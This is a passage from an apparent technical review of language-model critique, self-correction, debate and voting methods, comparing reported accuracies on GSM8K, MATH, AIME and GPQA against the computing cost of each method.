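On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4's verdicts raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.2 to 75.0 per cent and LLaMA's from 69.7 to 72.4 per cent. The models' own verifiers could have changed very little there, because they flagged only 0.6 per cent of Gemma's answers and 3.0 per cent of LLaMA's for revision, although nearly a third of the answers were wrong. On GSM8K, Gemma's own verifier flagged 27.9 per cent of answers for revision, although 63.7 per cent were wrong.

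GPT-4 can solve more than 90 per cent of GSM8K itself, so a user with access to it would do far better to ask it the questions directly. The experiment is more useful for separating the skill of judging when an answer needs revision from the skill of repairing it. With perfect verdicts from the answer key, Gemma fixed 2.1 per cent of its wrong GSM8K answers before training and 17.4 per cent afterwards. Training on its own critiques therefore made Gemma much better at repair, but it gained almost nothing from this without an outside signal for when to revise.

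A more capable outside verifier did not always help. In a further test, LLaMA, already trained on its own correct solutions, scored 42.7 per cent on GSM8K. Its accuracy was 42.8 per cent with its own small verifier but fell to 31.5 per cent with GPT-3.5 as the verifier, even though GPT-3.5 had the higher F1 score (59.7 against 47.3). This is probably because the researchers had tuned the small verifier, but not GPT-3.5, to request a revision only when its confidence was high enough for the revision to improve accuracy.

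### Critique-RL, step by step

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on the two-player study, trained critics by reinforcement learning in *Critique-RL*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Their method needs an answer key during training but not afterwards, and it doesn't need critiques from a stronger model. In the main experiments, the author model and the critic both start from the same version of Qwen2.5, with either 3 or 7 billion parameters.

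The researchers first trained the author model to solve problems and to revise its solutions in response to critiques, and then left it unchanged. They trained the critic on 6,000 examples to teach it the format of a critique, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

#### Why rewarding revisions is not enough

Xi and colleagues tested three rewards for a critic, using the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The first, an obvious choice, gave 1 if the revised answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The second rewarded the change in correctness, giving +1 when the revision corrected a wrong answer and −1 when it made a right answer wrong. The third gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, and 0 for any wrong final answer.

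With the plain reward and the change reward, the critic became too cautious. The break rate fell, but the fix rate hardly improved. With the reward that favoured fixes, the critic became too aggressive, and the author model fixed more answers but did not break fewer. In all three cases, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

The plain reward causes this problem because it depends on what the author model does with the critique. If the critic rejects a right answer and the author model ignores it, the critic still receives 1. If the critic rejects a wrong answer and the author model fails to repair it, the critic receives 0, the same as for approving the wrong answer. A critic can also receive about two thirds of the maximum reward by approving everything, because the 3-billion-parameter author model starts at 66 per cent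 on GSM8K.

The reward that favours fixes has a different flaw. The critic gains 1 for fixing a wrong answer and loses 0.2 for spoiling a right one, so its net reward is zero when it spoils five right answers for every wrong one it fixes. Accuracy, however, falls whenever the critic spoils more answers than it fixes.

#### The two stages

In stage one, the author model writes a solution, and the critic judges each step and then the final answer. The critic scores 1 if its verdict on the final answer agrees with the answer key and 0 otherwise. The author model doesn't revise its solution at this stage, so revisions can't hide the critic's mistakes.

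In stage two, the author model revises its solution after reading the critique. Let *R* be 1 if the revised answer is right and *V* be 1 if the critic's verdict on the original answer was right, with 0 otherwise in both cases. Then

reward = *R* + *βV*,

where *β* sets how much the verdict counts. A penalty also discourages the critic from drifting too far from its stage-one version, so that it keeps its judgement while learning to give useful advice. The paper gives *β* as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, but reports that the results don't depend much on it.

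With *β* = 0.2, if the author model keeps a right answer, the critic's reward is 1.2 for approving it and 1 for rejecting it. Rejecting a wrong answer that the author model can't repair gives the critic a reward of 0.2 instead of 0. The critic is therefore rewarded for judging accurately even when its verdict doesn't change the final answer.

#### Results

These are the accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter author model, in per cent. The last column shows how often the critic's verdicts on MATH were right.

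| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – |
| Trained by imitation only | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Rewarded for revisions only | 53.9 | 81.3 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.7 | 85.2 |

The advantage over revision-only training is 4.5 points on MATH and 6.4 on GSM8K. On AQuA, the total gain from having a critic is six questions out of 254. For the smaller model on MATH, leaving out stage one lowered accuracy from 48.6 to 47.6 per cent, and leaving out stage two lowered it to 45.9.

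Xi and colleagues also compared Critique-RL with Self-Refine, using the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They trained the Self-Refine model by imitation on the same critique data, which made it a stronger baseline than the usual prompted version. Accuracy was 66.0 per cent without a critic, 71.4 after one round of Self-Refine, 72.7 after two rounds, and 75.9 with Critique-RL. A separate critic trained only by imitation reached 69.1 per cent, so in this test a separate critic outperformed Self-Refine only after reinforcement learning.

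Another alternative is to train the author model itself. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 49.8 per cent when the researchers rewarded it directly for right answers. It reached 56.5 per cent with SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself, and 58.4 per cent with Critique-RL's separate critic. SCoRe thus gained 10.8 points with a single model, compared with 12.7 points for Critique-RL.

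The 49.8 per cent for direct training looks low. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists a Qwen2.5-7B model trained by reinforcement learning that scores 69.1 per cent on a set of 500 MATH problems. The training data and prompts differ, but that model solves more problems without a critic than Xi and colleagues' author model does with one. Xi and colleagues' comparison shows that a trained critic can help a fairly weak author model, but not that training a critic is a better use of training than training the author model.

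The author model in these experiments had also been trained to follow critiques, which probably reduced the resistance to correct feedback that Jiang and colleagues observed. When the trained 7-billion-parameter critic critiqued Qwen2.5-72B's answers, accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose only from 79.1 to 80.3 per cent. A critic trained by imitation barely changed that model's accuracy, so the extra training still helped, but much less than it helped the original author model.

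### RefCritic and the value of a right verdict

*RefCritic* combines the same two kinds of reward. The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. When it correctly rejects a wrong solution, the author model revises that solution eight times, and the critic receives an additional reward equal to the fraction of those revisions that are correct. The author models and critics started as copies of either Qwen2.5-14B or a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size.

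Before using these rewards, the researchers trained critics to imitate a larger model. On the 2025 AIME problems, this raised the accuracy of the Qwen critic's verdicts from 51.8 to 80.6 per cent. But the author model's accuracy rose only from 14.4 per cent before revision to 15.0 per cent after it, compared with 14.5 per cent after untrained self-critique. The researchers concluded that the critic had often reached the right verdict through shallow or faulty reasoning, and that its advice was too vague to act on.

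The 80.6 per cent is also below the roughly 86 per cent that a critic would have reached on the same mix by rejecting every answer, since only 14.4 per cent of the author model's answers were right.

Reinforcement learning made the critiques more useful. These are the Qwen author model's accuracies after one revision, in per cent:

| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
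| Untrained copy (self-critique) | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Imitation | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Imitation, then reward for verdicts only | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Imitation, then reward for verdicts, then for verdicts and revisions | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The last two critics had the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, so the difference of 1.3 to 2.1 points between them can be attributed to the reward for revisions. Most of the improvement came from the reward for verdicts, even though a verdict contains no advice. One likely reason is that the critic learned to check solutions more thoroughly, since its average output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens.

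A critic that writes 3,500 tokens has enough space to solve the problem itself. The researchers screened the imitation examples to remove leaked solutions, but subtler hints could have remained, as in Cupiał and colleagues' experiment. To separate the gain due to diagnosis from the gain due to re-solving, we would need the trained critic's score when solving these problems alone, as in the experiments of Ning and colleagues.

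The DeepSeek reasoning model gained less on most of these problems, perhaps because it was already a strong solver. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 77.7 to 78.8 per cent with untrained self-critique and to 80.3 with the trained critic. The critic was trained on mathematics, not science, and helped very little on GPQA's science questions, where accuracy was 58.7 per cent before revision, 57.7 with self-critique and 59.3 with the trained critic.

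#### What thirty problems can support

The researchers also used the 14-billion-parameter critic with larger models on AIME 2025. For each problem, the critic judged 32 answers and discarded those it considered wrong, and a majority vote among the rest chose the final answer. No model revised its answer, so this experiment tests the critic as a verifier. For QwQ, voting after the trained critic's filtering scored 1.5 points higher than a plain vote and 1.1 points higher than a vote filtered by QwQ's own verdicts.

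AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a gain of 1.5 points is less than half a problem. The gain can be a fraction of a problem because the researchers averaged the results of 1,000 random draws from a pool of 128 answers per problem. This removes most of the chance variation in which answers are included in the vote, but it doesn't show how the critic would perform on different problems.

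Suppose the critic raised the chance of a correct vote on one problem from 30 to 75 per cent and changed nothing on the other 29. The average gain would be 1.5 points, with a standard error across problems of 1.5 points, and it would disappear if the competition had set a different problem instead of that one. The evidence would be stronger if the critic had helped a little on many problems, but the average alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

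Results for the other larger models, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5-72B, are mostly similar, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from the same 30 problems and all of these models derive from Qwen. The revision experiments provide better evidence for the critic. The gain on AIME 2025 is about two problems, but on the much larger OlympiadBench, the Qwen author model gains nearly ten points.

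### Weak critics for strong author models

A critic weaker than the author model can't contribute much by solving the problem itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such critics without training them first. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticised the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4's answers to GPQA questions and to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and Phi-4 then revised its answers.

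To study the quality of critiques, they also reused one critique per question for all of Phi-4's first answers to that question. They chose the critique at random or picked one that had led to a fix or a break. The scores below are for GPQA and count a question as solved if any attempt is right.

| Critique | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 74.8 | 83.8 |
| Matching critique for each answer | 52.0 | 77.3 | 90.4 |
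| One that had led to a fix, reused | 51.5 | 80.3 | 92.4 |
| Random, reused | 52.0 | 72.2 | 87.4 |
| One that had led to a break, reused | 51.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |

Bad critiques did the most harm with four attempts, lowering the score by 6.6 points. With sixteen attempts, the scores with bad critiques and with no critique differed by only one question. On IFEval, however, even the worst critiques led to much better results than no critique (88.0 per cent against 77.8 per cent with sixteen attempts). Any reminder to recheck the instructions may help on this benchmark.

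Scores over many attempts are a poor measure of accuracy on multiple-choice questions, because sixteen random guesses would nearly always include the right option. Critiques can therefore raise these scores just by making the author model change its answer more often. With one attempt, which is what a user normally sees, the gain on GPQA was 1.5 points, or three questions.

Reusing critiques is close to the comparison suggested earlier, in which an author model receives a critique of a different draft. The matching critiques did better than the random reused ones by five points with four attempts and three points with sixteen. But each attempt in the matching condition also received a different critique, and this variety could have raised the score even if the critiques were no better at diagnosing the individual drafts.

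In a separate test, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 AIME problems. Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy rose from 71.7 to 75.0 per cent, a gain of two problems, although the critic could solve only 40.0 per cent alone. This fits the small effect of critic size in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but Jin and colleagues did not compare the weak critic's critique with the strong model's own, which might have helped as much.

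The researchers also used weak critiques to train the author model. It learned to give, without a critique, the response it would have given with a useful one. Average accuracy on 121 GPQA questions rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent at the best point in training, but fell to 39.3 by the end. The researchers identified the best point using the same questions, so 42.7 is probably an overestimate. On IFEval, the improvement was larger and steadier, from 61.6 to about 68.7 per cent.

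### Training the author model to criticise itself

If training can turn a copy of the author model into a good critic, the author model might benefit from the same training. Wang and colleagues tested this with self-critique fine-tuning. They had a reasoning model answer problems and criticise its own answers, then trained it on the critiques that ended with the correct answer. They used no critiques from other models.

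This training improved the model's first answers, before any critique. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 55.6 to 60.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 39.4 to 45.4 per cent on AIME 2025. A control trained on the model's own correct solutions reached 57.9 and 40.2 per cent. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose by 3.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.7 for a larger model and 0.5 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same as the control, with 48.7 per cent against 48.5.

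The researchers also trained the same model on critiques from DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was again 60.2 per cent. The stronger critic's examples raised the share of problems it solved at least once in sixteen attempts from 86.7 to 90.0 per cent, a difference of one problem out of 30.

They then had these models correct another model's answers to AIME 2024, which were 23.3 per cent accurate. The untrained DeepSeek model lowered accuracy to 20.0 per cent. The version trained on its own critiques raised it to 33.3 per cent, and the version trained on R1's critiques raised it to 40.0 per cent. A version with further reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4o graded the quality of the model's self-checks, raised it to 50.0 per cent.

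Critique training made these models better critics, but each would have scored higher by ignoring the answers it received and answering alone. The model trained on its own critiques scores 60.2 per cent alone, and the one with further training scores 63.1. Most of the critics in Tang and colleagues' experiments would also have scored higher alone.

Chen and colleagues found that training models to solve problems taught them little about judging solutions, and that training them directly to judge worked better. Models that learned to verify their own solutions also became better at judging other models' solutions, so the skill is not tied to a particular author model.

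#### Training a model when to change its answer

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained the reviser instead of the critic. Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters answered science questions, received feedback and answered again. The reward depended on both answers:

| First answer | Revised answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
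| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The model's reward is 1.6 lower if it changes a right answer to a wrong one than if it keeps the right answer, and 1.1 higher if it corrects a wrong answer than if it leaves it wrong. This reward therefore discourages spoiling right answers more strongly than it encourages correcting wrong ones, the opposite of the reward that made Xi and colleagues' critic too aggressive.

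Before training, feedback barely changed the 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over chemistry, biology and earth science, which went from 45.3 to 45.4 per cent. After training, feedback raised it from 46.6 to 55.6 per cent. Feedback had lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about one point before training, but raised it by nearly 14 points afterwards. A simpler reward for correct final answers produced almost no improvement in the larger model, because the additional wrong answers it corrected were nearly offset by additional right answers it changed to wrong ones.

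On the earth science questions, the smaller model changed its answers far more often after training, usually for the better, so training did not simply make it more cautious. Before training, it corrected none of its wrong answers and changed 4 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. After training, those figures were 37 per cent and 9 per cent.

The feedback came from templates that challenged the answer, asked for a check or expressed approval, without giving any information about the question. The model therefore had to find the error itself, so the results are better evidence about self-checking on request than about using another model's critique. Part of the gain came from an extra model of the same size, which read the candidate answers, reasoned briefly and chose the final one. Without it, the 9-billion-parameter model reached 53.0 per cent after feedback, 6.4 points above its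 first answers.

### A different model or a trained one?

The evidence on mathematics suggests that the benefit comes mainly from training. In RefCritic's Qwen experiment, using an untrained copy of the author model as the critic raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 0.1 points, while using a trained copy raised it by 6.8. Training made the copy different from the author model, but both started with the same knowledge. SCoRe's result suggests that one model can get much of the same benefit when it acts as both author and critic.

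A separate critic still has some advantages. A developer can train it without changing the author model and use it with several author models. It may also be easier to train a model for one role than for two, which could explain Critique-RL's remaining lead of 1.9 points over SCoRe. These advantages would come from specialisation, and wouldn't require the critic to come from another developer or make different mistakes from the author model.

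To measure the value of using a different model as the critic directly, researchers would have to give the same critique training to a copy of the author model and to an equally capable model from another family, then have both criticise the same drafts. The QwQ comparison instead sets a trained outside critic against QwQ's untrained judgement of its own answers. Training QwQ to judge its own answers might close or even reverse the 1.1-point gap.

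The answer may differ for commonsense and science questions, because practice in criticism doesn't teach a model facts it lacks. This may be why training on mathematical critiques improved GPQA scores so little. Of these studies, only Zhang and colleagues' included CommonsenseQA, and the verdicts that helped there came from GPT-4, a much more knowledgeable model.

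## Groups of models, majority votes and equal computing cost

Running a critic, trained or not, uses computation that could generate more answers instead. Huang and colleagues compared debate with voting among copies of one model, using the same number of responses for each, and voting did better. Different models might benefit more from debate because they make different mistakes. But they can also vote without reading each other's work, so a fair test has to give critique and voting the same amount of computation.

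### Matching the cost

How much computing a critique takes depends on what we count. Suppose a question and its instructions take 200 tokens, a rationale 400 and a critique 300. The author model reads 200 tokens and writes 400. The critic reads the question and the draft (600 tokens) and writes 300. The reviser reads the question, draft and critique (900 tokens) and writes 400. The last column shows how many independent answers the author model could give with the same amount of computing.

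| Way of counting | Draft | Critique | Revision | Equivalent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tokens written | 400 | 300 | 400 | 2.75 |
| Tokens read and written | 600 | 900 | 1,300 | 4.7 |
| Price, if reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one | 440 | 420 | 580 | 3.3 |

The majority vote used for comparison should therefore have three to five answers. If the critic is a larger model that costs ten times as much per token, the whole procedure costs as much as 12 of the author model's answers at the prices in the last row. An answer from the larger model would cost as much as ten, so a user who can afford the critique and revision could ask the larger model the question directly instead.

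Debates cost more than the number of calls suggests, because the models keep reading each other's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use the same number of tokens. If *K* models debate for *T* rounds, and *r* is the share of an independent answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads, then

equivalent answers = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*.

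With the token counts above, *r* is 400/600. Three models debating for three rounds make nine calls. These calls use as many tokens as 17 independent answers if the models read only the previous round, or 27 if they reread the whole discussion each time.

A vote and a debate don't always have to use exactly the same amount of compute to be compared. If the vote does at least as well and uses no more compute, the debate was a poor use of compute. But a gain can be attributed to the debate only if the vote used at least as much compute.

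Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies of groups of models. In 123 comparisons, a group had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of these it did not beat a method that uses several samples, such as a vote. Most of those 53 wins over a single answer had been small enough to be chance. Six of the nine studies set out to question the value of such groups, so the proportion may not hold for the literature as a whole.

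### Mixed groups and identical copies

In *ReConcile*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) had ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 discuss questions for up to three rounds. Each model gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence score, read what the others had written, and answered again. A vote weighted by confidence decided the result. The prompts also included a few human explanations that had led one of the other models to correct a mistake.

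On 100 StrategyQA questions, the mixed group of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 scored 79.0 per cent, while three copies of ChatGPT using the same procedure scored 72.2. The researchers attribute the difference to the variety of models. But ChatGPT alone scored 67.3 per cent, compared with 69.3 for Bard and 73.7 for Claude 2, so replacing the other two with ChatGPT also made the group weaker. Three copies of Claude 2 would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers did not repeat this test on maths.

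The discussion itself does seem to have helped on StrategyQA. The mixed group's vote was 74.3 per cent accurate before the discussion and 79.0 after two rounds. Without the human explanations, however, the group finished at only 74.5 per cent. ChatGPT reached 74.7 by voting among nine of its own answers, with no partners and no such explanations. These are the accuracies on four sets of questions, in per cent:

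| Questions | Best member alone | Vote among nine ChatGPT answers | Mixed group after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 73.7 | 74.7 | 79.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.7 | 73.3 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| AQuA | 60.3 | 62.7 | 66.0 |

The majority vote matched the mixed group on GSM8K and nearly matched it on CommonsenseQA. On the harder MATH problems, GPT-4, Claude 2 and a specialised maths model together scored 58.3 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for the best of them alone. None of these comparisons shows what the mixed group would have scored by voting among nine of its own answers.

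Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting, using small open models. They formed 80 teams of three different models and had each team debate for three rounds. They then collected nine independent answers from the same three models and took a vote. Averaged over arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, debate reached 88.4 per cent and the vote 89.4. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it appeared again with a second set of questions. Debate did significantly worse on every benchmark except MMLU.

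Comparing debate and voting at the same number of answers gave debate an advantage. The researchers found that a debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as a vote among nine answers, enough for a vote among about 30.

The mixed teams overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of identical copies. This is evidence that models benefit more from a different model's reasoning than from their own. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from the first exchange. But six more independent answers improved accuracy at least as much as two rounds of discussion.

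A team's accuracy depended mainly on how good its members were. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7 per cent, teams of three middling ones 87.0, and teams of three weak ones 75.6. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, some of the weaker teams beat their best member by ten points or more after debating. In those cases the average gain was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with a vote among the same models, so the teams could benefit from variety without debate.

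A weaker model can also lower a group's accuracy. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o-mini in groups with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Debate lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA in every group they tried, and a group could get worse even when its stronger members outnumbered the weaker ones. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that mixed groups only occasionally did better than the best group of identical copies. For a user who already knows which model is best, three copies of that model are the baseline for judging a mixed group.

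### How much of the gain comes from voting?

A debate usually ends in a vote, so part of its advantage over a single answer has nothing to do with discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured this part by taking a vote among five copies' first answers, before they had read each other's. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Model and questions | Single answer | Vote before debate | Vote after two rounds |
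|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |

Debate beat a single answer in all four cases, but it beat a vote taken before the debate only for Qwen on CommonsenseQA. Over seven sets of questions and both models, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time. Voting on the first answers raised this to 74.7 per cent, but debating before the vote lowered it to 71.5. The vote without debate also took much less computation, since the debate needed the same five first answers before it could begin.

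Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how agents change their minds. Suppose an agent's belief is like an urn with ten balls, six of them for the right answer, so that it answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. It then sees five other agents' answers and adds a ball for each. If the others are also right 60 per cent of the time, on average three of the five new balls will be for the right answer, making nine out of 15, which is still 60 per cent. Individual agents may become more or less accurate, but the discussion doesn't improve their average. Statisticians call a process with this property a martingale.

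The theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them, whereas a useful critique gives the reader a reason to prefer one answer over another. The theorem therefore describes what happens when critique fails, but can't show that critique must fail. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies did stay roughly flat. Groups of different models can do better. In *ReConcile*, each of the three models became more accurate during the discussion, and in Ferreira and colleagues' debates, helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by almost two to one.

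Some of the poor results for debate may be due to technical problems. Ferreira and colleagues first found that debate among identical copies of a model scored 1.8 points lower than voting. They then noticed that some long debates had used all the space available for a model's text, leaving no room for a final answer, and that the scoring program had marked the missing answers wrong. When they reran those debates with more space, the gap fell to less than 0.1 points.

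Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, measuring tokens instead of model calls. Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B debated for three rounds and reached 56.7 per cent accuracy, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 answers reached 58.1 per cent with about 14,000. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the debate used 40 per cent more tokens.

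The same experiment included a control in which the models read messages about other questions, cut or repeated to match the length of the relevant ones. Accuracy was 55.0 per cent, only 1.7 points lower than with relevant messages. Most of the gain from another round may therefore have come from having another attempt. All five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions after a debate, compared with 2.4 per cent when they answered independently. A user who takes agreement as a sign of reliability would be misled much more often after a debate.

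These results are stronger evidence against debate among copies of one model than against critique by a different model, because a different model may contribute facts that copies given the same question cannot offer each other. The agents also read whole solutions rather than critiques written for them. Xu and colleagues' peer review experiments did use written reviews, but the gain over a smaller majority vote was modest.

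### Other models as a jury

*LLMs as a Jury* uses differences between models without any discussion among them. Qwen3-235B first wrote 12 candidate answers to each question. Three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each answered the question once, without seeing the candidates or each other's work. A candidate received one point for each outside model that reached the same answer, and the candidate with the most points won. If candidates tied or none matched an outside answer, the procedure chose the answer that Qwen3 had given most often.

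For comparison, Qwen3 also rated its own candidates from 0 to 10. The last column shows how often at least one of the 12 candidates was right, which is the most any selection method could achieve. All figures are in per cent.

| Questions | Majority vote | Qwen3's own ratings | Other models' answers | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
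| OlympiadBench | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MATH | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

Choosing candidates by the outside answers worked better than choosing by Qwen3's own ratings on all seven benchmarks. The advantage over the majority vote was clearest on OlympiadBench and AIME 2024, small on GPQA, and almost zero on GSM8K, where the majority was already right on nearly every question. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates instead, the results were similar, except that all three methods tied on AIME 2025. Outside answers also tied with the majority vote on GSM8K and nearly tied with it on MATH.

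No model in this experiment wrote a critique or revised an answer. A second model's different mistakes can therefore be useful even without criticism, because two models are less likely to agree on a wrong answer than on the right one.

The method uses 15 calls, and most of them may be unnecessary. A vote among four answers, one each from Qwen3 and the three other models, reached 70.0 per cent on AIME 2024. No selection from Qwen3's candidates could have scored that high, because none of the candidates was right on 13 of the 30 questions. On the other six benchmarks, the four-answer vote was within about three points of the 15-call method. A vote among 32 answers from Qwen3 alone reached only 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, and its accuracy stopped rising after about eight answers.

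As with *ReConcile*, some of the gain comes from the other models' ability. Leaving Claude or Kimi out of the vote lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 70 to 50 per cent, while leaving out Qwen3 or DeepSeek raised it to 77. To reduce the effect of ability, the study compared votes among different models with votes among repeated answers from a single model, averaged over the four models. The mixed votes were 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, but the difference on AIME 2025 and GPQA ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. According to the paper, a mixed vote doesn't beat its strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal.

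Adding a model that makes different mistakes doesn't always make a group's vote much more accurate. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi added Qwen2.5-7B to a group of Llama models, the correlation between their errors fell considerably, but the accuracy of the vote rose by only 0.3 points.

### Refining answers or sampling more

The strongest results for self-critique compared with voting come from *Refining Over Resampling*. A small model writes eight answers and revises each in four rounds. In each round, it continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. A vote among the eight revised answers decides the final one. The MATH columns use 500 problems, and all figures are in per cent.

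| Model | MATH, vote among eight | MATH, after refinement | OlympiadBench, vote among eight | OlympiadBench, after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4 | 58.0 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 56.2 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 59.2 | 65.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0 | 81.6 | 39.5 | 47.2 |

Both methods start with the same number of answers, but a vote among eight takes eight calls, while refinement takes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104. The later calls also process more text. If generating eight answers takes eight times as much computation as generating one, the paper's estimates imply that refinement with Qwen2.5-1.5B took about 34 times as much computation as the vote. The researchers acknowledge that they did not give voting the same amount of computation. Even if they had, voting might not have caught up, since Qwen3's votes stopped improving after about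 eight answers, but only a direct test could settle this.

Critique contributed very little to the largest gain. Without the critique step, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6 per cent on MATH, so rewriting and correcting accounted for 26 points and the critique for 2.4. Some of those 26 points may come from putting answers into a form the scoring program could read.

The study tracks a *recovery rate*, the share of all questions on which the majority answer changes from wrong to right in a round, and a *regression rate*, the share on which it changes from right to wrong. Unlike the fix and break rates, both are shares of all questions, so accuracy changes by the recovery rate minus the regression rate. The paper plots these rates without listing counts, but the net effect can be calculated from the accuracies. If refinement began from answers as accurate as those in the separate vote, Qwen2.5-1.5B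 recovered about 143 more MATH questions than it lost over the four rounds. On AIME 2025, Llama-3.1-8B lost one more question than it recovered.

For individual answers, correction sometimes did more harm than good, but the majority vote hid much of the damage. On one geometry problem with the answer 28°, a solution that had been right for two rounds ended at 112°, but five of the other seven solutions were right, so the vote was still correct. The paper presents one of those five as a success for critique. The critic had objected to a faulty argument and proposed the equation 124° + *x* + 90° = 180°, which would make *x* negative. The model rebuilt the solution without using this equation and got 28° again. The correct answer therefore seems to have come from solving the problem again more than from a correct diagnosis by the critic.

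### Spending a fixed budget

When a stronger model is available, the first thing to measure is how accurately it answers the questions on its own. A long critique from that model takes about as much compute as an answer from it, and the author model may then fail to use the critique. If the larger critic in the example wrote 50 tokens instead of 300, the whole procedure would take about as much compute as six of the author model's answers, while the larger model's own answer would still take as much as ten. The saving would be worthwhile only if the author model could act on such a short critique.

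Voting is the better choice when the available models are about equally good and the questions have short answers that a program can compare. Voting across several such models is usually more accurate than voting across repeated answers from one. Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong one. Another model's answer, or a critique that exposes the mistake, could change that result.

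The case for critique is stronger when there is no simple answer to vote on, as with schedules, programs and proofs, or when a long draft needs only a small repair. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a tiny critic that took very little computing to run raised scores on meeting scheduling by about ten points compared with revision alone. For multiple-choice questions and short maths problems, comparisons with equal computing favour voting, although no study here compared written critiques by a different model with a vote across a mix of models using the same number of tokens.

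The computing budget can vary by question. In *LLMs as a Jury*, two models answered first, and the other two answered only if the first two disagreed. This gave the same accuracy as always using all four, with an average of 2.2 calls on MATH and 3.2 on AIME 2024. The calls saved on easy questions could be used to critique answers to the disputed ones. Agreement is a less reliable reason to stop on science questions. All four models agreed on only 26 GPQA questions, and six of those shared answers were wrong, as described earlier.
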